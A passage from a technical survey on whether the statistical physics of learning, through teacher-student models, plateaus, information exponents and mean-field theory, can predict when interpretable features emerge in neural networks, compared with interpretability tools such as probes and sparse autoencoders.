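# Can the Statistical Physics of Learning Predict When Interpretable Features Emerge in Neural Networks?

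## What counts as a feature and what counts as a prediction

The statistical physics of learning treats a neural network in training much as physicists treat a gas or a magnet. It summarises the network's many interacting adjustable numbers with a few averages and derives equations for how those averages change. Mechanistic interpretability looks inside trained networks for parts a person can understand, such as a pattern of internal activity that goes with the colour blue or with French text. Researchers in both fields call what they study "features". If they mean the same thing, it should sometimes be possible to calculate, before a training run, which features will appear and when. How well this works varies a great deal between kinds of network, and comparing them requires fixed definitions of "feature" and "prediction".

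### Networks and training

A two-layer network takes in a list of numbers x, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it to a row of hidden units. Hidden unit k has one weight for each input number, and these weights together form its weight vector w_k. The unit multiplies each input by its weight, adds up the products and applies a nonlinear function g to the sum. A common choice for g is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation. The second layer adds up the K activations, each multiplied by a further weight:

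f(x) = a_1 g(w_1·x) + a_2 g(w_2·x) + … + a_K g(w_K·x)

The weights are the same for every input, while the activations change. For each input, the K activations form a vector h in a K-dimensional activation space.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are on the training data, such as the average squared difference between output and correct answer. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would change the loss, moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient. The obstacle to a theory is the complex behavior these simple rules produce together. Language models use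 a more elaborate design with many layers, the transformer, but they too have weights, a loss and an activation vector at each layer.

### Features and their arrangement

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, usually as a direction in activation space or as the preferred input of a hidden unit. If φ is the direction for "blue" and h is the network's state on the current input, the projection φ·h measures how strongly blue is present in that state. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, defines a feature more strictly, requiring that activity along the direction both predict the concept and influence the network's behaviour where the concept matters.

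Researchers look at directions because single units are often hard to interpret. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One possible cause is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of polysemantic units without superposition. Two features start on separate units, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but the directions stay at right angles and the network loses no information.

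Researchers use the word "feature" more loosely than any one definition allows. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and components of circuits among the things called features, and attributes the ambiguity to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network, from the content, which is what that thing represents. The distinction matters for forecasting because a theory could correctly predict when a new direction forms without indicating what it represents.

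A representation is sparse if only a few units or features are active on any given input. Sparsity is measured by counting the active features, so a network with ten thousand features might use thirty of them on one sentence. In a disentangled representation, separate factors of the data lie along separate directions that do not change with the other factors. With coloured shapes, the direction for red would be the same in red squares and red circles, so a detector fitted on squares would also work on circles. A compositional representation is built from reusable parts, so that the network handles new combinations of known parts correctly. The usual test is to withhold some combinations from training. For example, a network trained on red squares, blue squares and blue circles is then shown a red circle. A representation can have one of these properties without the others. A network with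 one dedicated unit for "red square" and another for "blue circle" is very sparse, but it has no separate direction for red and no reusable parts from which to represent a red circle.

### Probes, ablations and sparse autoencoders

A probe is a small classifier that researchers fit to a network's activations to predict a property labelled in advance, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If a linear probe succeeds, the information is present and easy to extract, but the network may not use it. Barez and colleagues also warn against elaborate probes, which can compute the property themselves from incidental cues. They recommend comparing results with those from probes fitted to random representations.

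To test for use, one has to interfere. An ablation removes a feature and measures what happens to the output. For a direction w, the standard operation subtracts from the activation vector its component along w:

h_new = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

If removing a direction lowers performance on the relevant task, the network was relying on something in that direction. Unchanged performance is harder to interpret, because the network may carry the same information elsewhere. A fuller test checks whether switching on the feature alone produces the behaviour, and whether unrelated behaviours stay the same.

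Probes and ablations both need a candidate. Sparse autoencoders supply candidates when nobody knows what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as a sum of learned directions, of which only a few are active at a time. Its encoder turns h into a much longer list of coefficients z, its decoder D turns z back into an approximation of h, and training minimises

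|h − D(z)|² + λ|z|₁

where |z|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, the other term pushes most coefficients to zero, and the researcher chooses λ to set the balance. Afterwards someone inspects the inputs on which a coefficient is largest and gives the direction a name. That someone need not be a person. To compare 100 random features of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet with 100 random neurons, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) had a second model, Claude 3 Opus, write the explanations and then predict activations on inputs it had not seen.

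Barez and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds often share fewer than half of their features. Frequent and clear features tend to recur, while rare ones vary. A claim that a rare feature "appeared at step 40,000" may therefore depend on which autoencoder the researcher trained.

These instruments support claims of different strength, which Shi and colleagues rank on six levels. At the first level, the activations only encode the feature's value. At the second, a stated class of decoder can read that value. The third requires recovering the feature's actual direction, and the fourth requires replacing the activations with their reconstruction without changing behaviour. The fifth requires interventions that change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and the sixth requires an account that predicts the results of experiments it was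 not fitted to. Most forecasts of feature formation concern the low and middle levels. They predict a feature's direction, and sometimes when it will form, but leave its causal role to later experiments.

### Teachers, students and overlaps

Physicists avoid the search for unknown features by choosing the features in advance. In the teacher-student setup, a fixed teacher network produces the labels and a student network, which may or may not have the same architecture, learns from them. The teacher's weight vectors are the true features, and physicists study whether the student's hidden units come to match them. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) connects this approach to spin glasses, which are magnetic materials whose random interactions stay fixed while the spins change. In learning, the teacher's patterns and the data it generates take the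 place of those fixed interactions.

An order parameter is an averaged quantity that summarises the state of the whole network. *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup* (2021) gives the usual ones explicitly. For N inputs, the overlap between student unit k and teacher unit m is

R_km = (1/N) w_k · w*_m

where w*_m is the teacher's weight vector. A matrix Q contains the overlaps of student units with one another, and a matrix T those of teacher units, which never change.

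A small example with invented numbers shows what the matrix R records. The teacher has four inputs and two ReLU units, with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1), and every second-layer weight is 1. Each teacher unit has overlap 1 with itself and 0 with the other. Early in training, a student with two hidden units has typically learned what the teacher units have in common but not how they differ. If both student units have weights (1, 0, 1, 0), the average of the teacher's two vectors, each has overlap (1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.5 with both teacher units. At specialisation, individual student units align with individual teacher units, which changes the matrix as follows.

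| Overlap R | Teacher unit 1 | Teacher unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Student unit 1, before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Student unit 2, before | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Student unit 1, after | 1 | 0 |
| Student unit 2, after | 0 | 1 |

The unspecialised student is already fairly good. If its units were linear, it would match the teacher perfectly, because its two weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's, (2, 0, 2, 0). With ReLU units, it makes errors. On the input (0, 1, 0, 1), the teacher's units compute sums of 2 and −2, and the ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the teacher outputs 2. Both student units compute 0, so the student outputs 0. The student can remove that error only if its two units learn different weights. Student unit 1 could equally well have aligned with teacher unit 2, and student unit 2 with teacher unit 1. Small differences in the random starting weights determine which pairing occurs.

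The student here has eight first-layer weights. With a million inputs it would have two million, but the same seven numbers would describe it: four student-teacher overlaps and three distinct student-student overlaps. For random Gaussian inputs, the average error depends on the first-layer weights only through these overlaps, so David Saad and Sara Solla's equations can track training using the overlaps alone. This simplification is harder to apply to real data. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) considers inputs generated from a smaller set of hidden coordinates, on which the teacher acts directly. Student and teacher vectors then belong to different spaces, so a plain product of their weights is undefined, and the overlap has to compare how the units respond.

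The description does not stay small in every network. When the number of hidden units grows with the number of inputs, the overlap matrix also grows, to a size that *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) calls prohibitive, so theorists need coarser summaries. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) uses a sequence of order parameters Q_1, Q_2, Q_3 and so on. In its simulations, with 200 hidden units and 50 inputs, the first two change early. The higher ones change later, which is when student neurons become strongly correlated with teacher neurons.

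### Large networks and sharp changes

Mean-field theory replaces the interactions among many units with their average effect. In a very wide network, each hidden unit contributes little to the output, so theorists can track the distribution of units rather than individual units. The calculation becomes exact only in the limit of infinite size. Simon and colleagues compare this with the ideal gas law, which physicists derive for infinitely many particles but which describes a real container of gas well. Researchers have to test by experiment, in each case, whether the networks in use are large enough for the comparison to hold.

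Phase transitions are sharp only in this limit. In physics, a phase transition is a sharp change in an order parameter as a control quantity crosses a threshold, as when a magnet loses its magnetism above a certain temperature. In a finite network, the change can be steep but is still smooth. Interpretability researchers use the term more freely, and Barez and colleagues apply it to any qualitative shift in behaviour or internal structure, sudden or gradual. The control quantity also differs. Much of the physics describes the network after learning has settled, as a function of the number of training examples, whereas interpretability studies usually follow one run through time. A theory of the settled state can predict how many examples specialisation requires without predicting the training step at which it happens.

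### Lazy and rich training

The scale of a network's output partly determines whether its hidden units turn towards the teacher at all. Simon and colleagues show this using a student with 200 hidden units, a teacher with three, and two-dimensional inputs. When the output is multiplied by 0.1, the student's weight vectors grow and gather around the teacher's directions. When it is multiplied by 30, they hardly move, but the loss still falls. The first case is called rich training, in which internal features change substantially, and the second is called lazy training, in which they barely change. A lazy network can fit its data by combining its initial random features through many tiny weight changes, so a falling loss is not evidence that any feature has formed.

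In the lazy regime, the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights, and a fixed function called the neural tangent kernel governs what it learns. The kernel measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), learning theorists define feature learning as change in this kernel during training. That definition is precise, but we can't tell from a change in the kernel what the network has learned to detect.

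Whether a theory predicts feature learning can depend on which large-network limit it uses. In *Microscopic and collective signatures of feature learning in neural networks*, Corti, Pacelli and colleagues (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer and the standard scaling of weights. If the width goes to infinity while the number of examples stays fixed, training leaves the distance between the internal representations of two classes unchanged. If both grow together, the distance shifts by a finite amount and the hidden weights become correlated. The average output has the same mathematical form in both limits, up to a rescaling, so the change is visible only inside the network. Corti and colleagues add that there is still no consensus on what "feature learning" means, even for networks this simple.

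### Known features and found features

In a teacher-student model, a feature is a vector chosen before training starts, whereas interpretability researchers use the word for a direction they find in a trained network and then name. With a teacher, researchers can compute the overlap R at every training step and check whether specialisation happens when the theory predicts. A language model has no teacher to compare with, so a mismatch between theory and measurement could mean either that the theory is wrong or that the network does not use the measured direction. Agreement is also ambiguous if a researcher who already knew the theory picked the matching direction out of thousands.

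Researchers can measure the size of the problem by building artificial activations from directions they know. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests sparse autoencoders this way, finding the best pairing of learned directions with true ones and averaging the size of their overlaps. These overlaps are essentially the entries of the physicist's matrix R after the units have been matched. In a similar experiment, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that three of four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance in the activations but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. On activations from real language models, autoencoders with parts frozen at random values matched fully trained ones in interpretability scores and several other standard tests. The synthetic features were statistically independent, unlike those of real networks, but the paper argues that correlations would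 make recovery even harder.

Some named directions have passed ablation tests, so these results do not cast doubt on all of them. Some tasks, such as arithmetic on a small set of numbers, have a structure simple enough that researchers can derive the expected features mathematically. These tasks lie between the two extremes and allow some of the cleanest comparisons.

### Four questions and three grades

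A theory of feature formation can predict up to four things: whether a feature forms, which feature it is (its direction and content), the order in which several features appear, and when each appears, measured in training steps or amount of data. A theory may predict the order without predicting the timing. In a teacher-student model, the theory starts with a list of candidate features, which partly determines in advance which features can form. In a language model, that list is most of what we would like to predict.

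The value of an answer also depends on how the theorist obtained it. An advance prediction is computed from the data, architecture and training settings before the run, with nothing fitted to the run. For the two-unit student, the theorist would use the teacher, the starting weights and the learning rate to calculate the step at which the entries of R move apart. The theorist may also measure statistics of the training data beforehand, since this requires no trained network.

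In a fitted prediction, researchers estimate constants from some runs and use them to forecast others. Barez and colleagues describe an example from language models, in which researchers fine-tuned small models on a task with varying amounts of data and fitted a law that forecasts whether the ability will have emerged in models trained with up to four times more computation. The law is useful, and it counts as a prediction because it can fail. But its constants contain information from trained networks that the theory did not supply.

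A retrospective account explains a feature after its identity and its time of appearance are known. Barez and colleagues judge that nearly all the evidence that internal changes give early warning of new behaviour is of this type, because researchers analyse the finished mechanism, construct a measure of it, and then apply the measure to checkpoints saved earlier in training. Choosing the measure afterwards is a problem for timing, because the choice can affect when the feature seems to appear. Accuracy that counts only exactly correct answers can jump at a step where the probability of the correct answer is rising smoothly, so two reasonable researchers could date the same feature differently. A retrospective measure can still provide stronger evidence later if someone fixes both the measure and its threshold and then applies them to a run that nobody has examined.

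## Hidden units that learn one teacher feature each

The oldest predictions of when features form are about when student units specialise. Saad and Solla published their equations in 1995, for a two-layer student with a few hidden units and a very large number of inputs. The equations use the teacher, the starting overlaps and the learning rate to predict in advance when the units will specialise. Physicists have since extended the approach to much wider networks, but for these the theory usually predicts only how the specialisation time grows with network size, not the training step at which it happens.

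### How the weights drop out

Saad and Solla assumed online gradient descent, in which each step uses one new example and no example comes back. Let d be the number of inputs, w_i the weight vector of student unit i, and w*_j that of teacher unit j. For an input x, student unit i computes the sum u_i = w_i·x/√d and teacher unit j computes u*_j = w*_j·x/√d. If e is the teacher's output minus the student's, η the learning rate and g′ the slope of the activation function, one step of gradient descent is

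w_i → w_i + (η/√d) e g′(u_i) x

To get the change in the overlap R_ij = w_i·w*_j/d, multiply both sides by w*_j and divide by d:

R_ij → R_ij + (η/d) e g′(u_i) u*_j

The input now enters only through the sums u and u*. For Gaussian inputs, these sums are also Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps (for instance, the average of u_i u*_j is R_ij). The average change in R therefore depends only on the current overlaps. Each step changes an overlap by about 1/d, so a visible change takes about d steps, over which the random effects of individual examples mostly cancel. As d goes to infinity, they cancel completely, and the overlaps follow a closed set of differential equations in which time is the number of steps divided by d.

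### The plateau

In the solutions, the error falls quickly, stays almost constant for a long time and then falls again. Shu Zhou, Jean Barbier and Sebastian Goldt explain in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* that Saad and Solla traced this plateau to a state in which every student unit has the same overlap with every teacher unit. The two-unit student with all four overlaps at 0.5 is in such a state. Units that are exactly alike receive the same average update and stay alike. But random starting weights always differ a little, and near this state small differences grow exponentially.

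Suppose the difference D between a unit's overlaps with two teacher units grows as D_0 e^(ct). It reaches 0.5 at time t = ln(0.5/D_0)/c. With c = 1, a starting difference of 0.01 gives t ≈ 3.9 and a starting difference of 0.001 gives t ≈ 6.2, so a tenfold smaller difference adds only 2.3 units of time. Random weight vectors in d dimensions have overlaps of about 1/√d. Students with more inputs therefore start closer to symmetry and take longer to leave it, but the extra time grows only as the logarithm of d.

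The equations predict which student unit will match which teacher unit, and when, from the starting overlaps. Knowing only that the starting weights were random is enough to predict the typical length of the plateau, but not the pairing.

### The information exponent

Exponential growth is the favourable case. With some activation functions, the pull towards a teacher unit almost vanishes when the overlap is small, so the student spends far longer near its random start. Mathematicians analyse this by writing the activation function as a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, such as He_1(z) = z, He_2(z) = z² − 1 and He_3(z) = z³ − 3z. For Gaussian inputs, Hermite polynomials of different degree are uncorrelated, so each degree contributes to the loss separately.

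When a student unit and a teacher unit have overlap R, the correlation between their degree-s parts is proportional to R^s. Gradient descent follows the slope of this correlation, which is proportional to R^(s−1). At R = 0.01, that factor is 1 for degree one, 0.01 for degree two and 0.0001 for degree three. Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath (2021) defined the information exponent as the lowest degree s with a nonzero coefficient. They proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, online gradient descent with d inputs needs about d examples to escape its random start if s is 1 or 2, and about d^(s−1) if s is larger. With 1,000 inputs, that means on the order of a thousand examples for s = 1 or 2, a million for s = 3 and a billion for s = 4.

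A forecast based on the exponent has to specify the input distribution and the training procedure as well as the target. Lorenzo Bardone and Goldt found that correlations among the hidden variables behind the inputs can lower the effective exponent and speed up learning. Yatin Dandi and colleagues showed that a network trained repeatedly on the same examples can learn directions that are hard for a network that uses each example once.

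### Wide networks learn the teacher as a whole first

Zhou and colleagues study student and teacher networks with the same width k, which grows in proportion to the number of inputs d. All second-layer weights are equal and fixed, and every training example is new. Because there are so many overlaps, the theory tracks their distribution instead of each one.

Early in training this distribution is a bell curve, and two averages, Q_1 and Q_2, determine its mean and width. The student learns the linear part of the teacher (the He_1 term) in about d/η steps and the quadratic part (the He_2 term) in about d²/η steps. The equations for these two stages contain no fitted constants. In simulations with 400 hidden units and 100 inputs, they track the loss down to its plateau for ReLU, tanh (an S-shaped function) and ELU (a smoother relative of ReLU).

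By then the student may have learned a good deal without having learned a single teacher feature. Matching the linear part means that the student's weight vectors have the same sum as the teacher's. Matching the quadratic part means that, for every input, the squares of the student's sums u_i add up to the same total as the squares of the teacher's. Both conditions hold for a three-unit student with the weights

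w_1 = (2w*_1 + 2w*_2 − w*_3)/3

w_2 = (−w*_1 + 2w*_2 + 2w*_3)/3

w_3 = (2w*_1 − w*_2 + 2w*_3)/3

On an input for which the teacher's sums are (1, 0, 0), the student's are (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). Both triples add up to 1, and so do their squares, even though every student unit mixes all three features. The teacher's cubes add up to 1, but the student's add up to 5/9. Only the parts of the activation function of degree three and higher can therefore correct the mixing and drive specialisation. A linear network learns its target one mode at a time, but it has no such parts, so its hidden units never need to specialise.

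### How long specialisation takes

Zhou and colleagues define r as the lowest degree above two that has a nonzero coefficient in the activation function. For tanh and ELU it is 3, and for ReLU it is 4. Once the student has learned the linear and quadratic parts, the overlap ω between one student unit and one teacher unit grows at each step by an average of roughly

η ω^(r−1)/(kd)

times a constant. Each student unit has k overlaps to start from, and the largest of k random overlaps is about √(log k/k). Growth is slowest while ω is small, so this starting value determines almost the whole waiting time. At a fixed learning rate, the time to specialise comes out proportional to k^(1+r/2)/(log k)^((r−2)/2).

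This estimate ignores noise. Each step uses a single example, so the update has a random component. Because a rule keeps the total size of the weights constant, this randomness slightly shrinks every overlap. For growth to outweigh shrinkage, the learning rate has to fall as the network gets larger. At the largest learning rate that allows this, the time becomes proportional to k^r/(log k)^(r−2).

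| Activation function | r | Steps at a fixed learning rate | Steps at the largest allowed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh, ELU | 3 | k^2.5/(log k)^0.5 | k^3/log k |
| ReLU | 4 | k^3/log k | k^4/(log k)^2 |

A single student unit learning from a single teacher unit with information exponent r would need about d^(r−1) examples. The wide network needs k times as many because each student unit has to pick out one of k teacher units, and the training signal contains only their combined output.

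Zhou and colleagues tested the law for a fixed learning rate in simulations with η = 0.1 and k = d up to 560. They recorded the first step at which the best matching of student to teacher units rose 0.1 above its plateau value. For activation functions with r from 3 to 6, these times grow with k as the theory predicts. They did not test the k^r law in the same way, since that would require lowering the learning rate as the networks grow.

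Both laws leave out a constant factor. The exponent is an advance prediction, but the actual step for a large network is a fitted prediction, because the constant must first be estimated from a smaller network. The derivation also assumes that the other overlaps do not, on average, cancel the growth of the leading one. The paper supports this assumption numerically but does not prove it.

### Quadratic shielding

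Surprisingly, a law that omits noise fits runs with a learning rate of 0.1. Zhou and colleagues propose that quadratic shielding explains this. A step on a single example pushes the weights partly in random directions, and most of this push disturbs the student's existing linear and quadratic match to the teacher. Later steps restore the match on the d²/η timescale, long before the disturbance can affect specialisation. Only the random movements that leave the match intact accumulate, and they are much weaker.

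If ε measures the size of the degree-r part of the activation function, the noise in a single step has a variance proportional to ε², whereas the noise that accumulates is proportional to ε⁴. For ReLU, the theory predicts a resulting speedup of about 75 times, with the same power of k as before. The derivation assumes that the restoring effect is strong enough, so a separate experiment tested this. Sixteen students started from identical weights and trained on different streams of examples, with k = d = 100. On the plateau, their overlaps drifted apart by an amount that scaled as ε² over short intervals and ε⁴ over longer ones, as the explanation requires.

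The activation function also affects what the specialised units detect. Beyond its linear part, ReLU has only even-degree components, which are the same for a weight vector and its negative. Some student units therefore end up with an overlap of −1 instead of 1, depending on their starting weights. Such a unit's weight vector lies along the correct axis, but the unit is active on the inputs for which the teacher's unit is inactive. With fixed second-layer weights, the student cannot correct this and stays in an imperfect state. Tanh units all end up with the correct sign, although some pairs of student units temporarily point in opposite directions and cancel each other. ELU units align correctly from the start.

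### How much data is enough in principle

The calculations so far follow a particular training algorithm. A second line of work instead studies the Bayesian posterior, which weights every possible student by its prior probability and by how well it fits n training examples. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) calculates what a typical student from this distribution looks like when k is proportional to d and n = αd². Up to a threshold in α, the student learns only non-linear combinations of the teacher's weights, in effect the best quadratic approximation of the teacher. Its error is the same whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or all ±1, so physicists call this the universal phase. Above the threshold, student units align with teacher units.

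The student first learns the features that most strongly influence the output. If the teacher's second-layer weights are all equal, almost all units specialise together. If they vary, the units with the largest weights specialise at the smallest α, because their features stand out most clearly from the noise in the labels. *Statistical physics of deep learning*, a longer study by the same group, tests this with 200 inputs, 100 hidden units and second-layer weights of about ±1.34 and ±0.45. The calculated overlaps become nonzero first for the units with large weights. For tanh, the units with small weights follow at α ≈ 5, or about 200,000 examples. Sampled students show the same two steps. The theory thus predicts the order of specialisation in advance, using only the strength of each feature in the teacher. It relies on the replica method, which is not rigorous, though the group conjectures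 that its results are exact for activation functions without a quadratic part.

Physicists also distinguish continuous transitions, in which the overlap grows from zero, from discontinuous ones, in which it jumps. For networks with few hidden units, Elisa Oostwal, Michiel Straat and Michael Biehl (2021) found that the transition is continuous for ReLU and discontinuous for three or more sigmoidal (S-shaped) units, a class that includes tanh. For wide networks, Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, report a discontinuous transition in a theory that covers activation functions in general. In wide networks, ReLU and tanh differ mainly before the threshold. The error of a ReLU student declines steadily as it learns the quadratic part. Tanh has no quadratic part, so the error stays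 flat until the threshold and then drops suddenly.

For networks with two hidden layers, *Statistical physics of deep learning* also predicts the order in which the layers specialise. In its equations, the overlap in the second layer can be nonzero only if the overlap in the first layer is. Sampled students with varied output weights do specialise layer by layer, starting from the input side. The paper also replaces the Gaussian inputs with small images of handwritten digits, labelled by a random tanh teacher with one hidden layer. The predicted error remained accurate except when data were scarce. These inputs are more realistic, but the features are still those of an artificial teacher.

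### Why practical algorithms miss the threshold

The sampler in these comparisons started at the teacher's own weights, so the results show that specialised students exist and have the predicted overlaps, but not that training would find them. From random starting weights, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampling method that moves through the space of weights like a particle with momentum, soon reaches the error of the universal phase and then stops improving. Adam, a standard optimiser, also gets stuck on a plateau. When the second-layer weights take only a few distinct values, the time needed to leave the plateau grows exponentially with d. For Gaussian second-layer weights, the tests were inconclusive.

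Extra hidden units help only up to a point. When a student with 500 hidden units was trained with Adam on a teacher with 100, it reached the error expected from averaging five unspecialised students, but not the lower error of a specialised student.

The exponential wait is compatible with the powers of k found by Zhou and colleagues because the studies use different amounts of data. The equilibrium studies reuse a fixed set of αd² examples, whereas online training draws a new example at every step and needs at least k^2.5 of them. For a ReLU network with k = d = 200, d² is 40,000 and k³/log k is about 1.5 million, before constant factors. Together the results suggest that a number of examples proportional to d² is enough in principle to identify the teacher's features, that the tested algorithms cannot do so in a reasonable time, and that ordinary gradient descent succeeds with far more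 data. A threshold calculated from information alone is therefore a lower bound on the data a real training run will need.

### Nine units out of 512

In the wide teacher-student networks, a large share of the hidden units specialise, but very few may do so when the target depends on a single feature. Göring, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Mean Field Model of Feature Learning*, trained ReLU networks with 35 inputs and 512 hidden units on a sparse parity task. The correct output is the product of four of the inputs, each either 1 or −1, and the other 31 are irrelevant. No smaller group of inputs gives any information about the answer, so the network has to discover all four. Training used gradient descent with weight decay and added noise, which in the long run samples from a Bayesian posterior.

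The network's output had no correlation with the target until the number of training examples passed a critical value, above which the correlation rose abruptly. After the transition, only 9 of the 512 hidden units were strongly correlated with the target, and these nine had much larger weights on the four relevant inputs than on the other inputs. The remaining units stayed close to their starting state.

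A plain mean-field theory predicts the transition but not the sparsity. In this theory, each unit responds only to the average output of the others, so all units follow the same probability distribution. The calculation adjusts this distribution until the average output it produces matches the average output used to derive it. For small datasets, the only solution has no unit responding to the target. Above a critical dataset size, that solution becomes unstable and the units begin to align. Göring and colleagues found that the theory roughly predicts this onset, but that the predicted error then falls much more slowly than the error of real networks.

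They attribute the gap to competition between units. All units receive the same error signal, but a unit that happens to start out better aligned with the target gets a larger update from it. As this unit improves, the remaining error shrinks, and weight decay dominates the other units' updates and keeps them small. In the mean-field theory, each unit responds to the same fixed average, so no unit can suppress the others by improving first, and all of them align weakly.

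Restoring every interaction would make the theory unsolvable again. The authors instead changed the penalty on the weights. In the plain theory the penalty is the same for every input. In the corrected version each input j has its own penalty ρ_j, which the calculation adjusts to approximately

ρ_j ≈ 1/(average of w_j²)

where w_j is a unit's weight on input j and the average runs over the units. If the weights on a relevant input grow a little, their penalty falls, which lets them grow further. Weights on irrelevant inputs stay small and keep a high penalty. Statisticians know this device as automatic relevance determination. The units are still independent draws from one distribution, but the distribution now has heavy tails, so a few units align strongly while most do not.

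The correction also removes an unrealistic dependence on the number of inputs, d. In the plain theory with unlimited data, the feature can form only if the noise variance is below a limit proportional to 1/√d. In the corrected theory, this limit depends on the number of relevant inputs rather than d, provided that the weights on relevant inputs are already slightly larger than the others. Göring and colleagues compared predicted and measured test error over a grid of dataset sizes and noise levels. The corrected theory's predictions closely matched the measured boundary between success and failure, including a range in which moderate noise reduces the amount of data required.

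This result is mixed as a forecast. The correction came after the plain theory's failures were known, so it explains the sparsity only in retrospect. The boundary is a better test, because the theory's one new constant hardly affects the results. The theory describes the network after training has settled, so it doesn't predict the training step at which a feature appears. The paper also cautions that the correction may suit mainly tasks with sparse structure. If a feature depended equally on all inputs, no particular input's penalty could fall.

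### Starting weights and disentanglement

If this explanation of the nine units is right, the random starting weights determined which units they would be. In wide teacher-student networks, too, each unit tends to grow towards the teacher unit it already overlaps most. The starting weights can also affect whether any units specialise. In the equilibrium experiments, samplers with the same data, architecture and prior produced specialised units when they started from the teacher's weights, but none within practical time when they started from random weights.

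Zhou and colleagues initialise the student with the teacher's weights plus noise half as large, which gives each unit an overlap of about 0.9 with its partner in the teacher. From this start, five averaged quantities reproduce the whole training run. No comparably small set of equations is known to cover specialisation from a random start, so predictions are most complete when the student already has the features.

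This dependence has a bearing on disentanglement, which is not the same thing as specialisation. The unspecialised three-unit student mixes three features in every unit, but it has not lost them. The teacher's first sum, for example, is

u*_1 = (2u_1 − u_2 + 2u_3)/3

Before the activation function is applied, the three features lie along orthogonal directions, so a linear probe would recover each of them exactly. This representation is disentangled by the usual definition, even though every unit is polysemantic. After ReLU sets the negative sums to zero, a linear probe can no longer recover the features exactly. In a specialised student, each feature has its own unit, so the activation function cannot mix them.

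A researcher who inspected single units in the equilibrium experiments would therefore find interpretable units in one student and mixed units in another, even though the same teacher labelled the data for both. Mixed units are thus not evidence that a task lacks separate features. Predicting whether single units will be interpretable requires knowing where training starts and how long it runs, as well as the data and the architecture.

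## Features that appear long after the training data are fitted

In Saad and Solla's equations, every training step uses a new example, so the network has no training set to memorise. A network trained repeatedly on a fixed set can fit those examples long before it does well on new ones. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported an extreme case in small transformers trained on half the entries in tables of modular arithmetic. For division modulo 97, accuracy was nearly perfect on the training half within a thousand steps but took close to a million to reach that level on the withheld half. Power's team called this delayed improvement grokking.

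Grokking is a good test for theories of feature formation because the network changes internally while its training error stays nearly constant. Theorists have made the most progress on two systems. One is a single neuron that has to find one hidden direction in random data, and theory gives the amount of data it needs. The other is a network that learns modular addition, and several theories address different parts of what it learns.

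### A direction that the gradient cannot see

*Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Montanari and Wang, 2026) studies labels that depend on a few hidden directions in the input. Its main example is phase retrieval. The input x is a random Gaussian vector with d entries, and the label is y = (w*·x)², where w* is a hidden unit vector. The student network is a single neuron with a GeLU activation, a smooth relative of ReLU. Each step of gradient descent uses all n examples. The feature has formed when the neuron's weight vector w points roughly along w* or its opposite. In the experiments, success means a cosine of at least 0.5.

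The square makes w* hard to find because the inputs x and −x have the same label. An average of the inputs, weighted by any function of their labels, therefore tends to zero, so the gradient contains no useful information about w* at first. Montanari and Wang prove that, in the limit of large n and d, the weights still have zero overlap with w* after any fixed number of steps. By then the neuron has begun to overfit its training examples.

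The information is in the curvature of the loss. The Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Each of its eigenvectors is a direction in weight space, and the eigenvalue is the curvature along that direction. If the eigenvalue is negative, the loss bends downwards on both sides, so a small displacement along that direction grows. For a single neuron, the Hessian is

H = (1/n)(g_1 x_1x_1ᵀ + … + g_n x_nx_nᵀ)

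where the number g_i depends on the label of example i and on the neuron's current output. The curvature along a unit vector v is the average of g_i (v·x_i)².

Suppose the neuron's weighted sum is near zero on some example. Montanari and Wang use the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors below 1 and linear above. An example with label 9 then has g ≈ −0.8. The example's component along w* is 3 or −3, so it contributes −0.8 × 9 = −7.2 to the average along w*, but only −0.8 on average along an unrelated direction. An example with a label near 0 has g ≈ 0.25 and adds almost nothing along w*, but 0.25 along other directions. Both effects make the loss bend downwards more along w* than elsewhere.

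With too little data, random variation hides this difference. The eigenvalues of a random matrix of this kind fill a band that narrows as n/d grows. Below a critical value of n/d, the eigenvectors at the lower edge of the band have no overlap with w*. Above it, a single negative eigenvalue separates from the band, and its eigenvector points partly along w*. This separation is called the Baik–Ben Arous–Péché transition.

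### About six examples per dimension

Montanari and Wang calculate the critical ratio at each training step from mean-field equations, using the activation function, the loss, the learning rate and the distribution of starting weights. For the GeLU neuron, the ratio rises from 4.35 at the start to 5.85 after ten steps and levels off at about 6.0. The early steps, in which the neuron only overfits, thus make the feature harder to find. For a second activation function, which is close to a parabola near zero, the ratio rises from about 2.0 to about 3.6.

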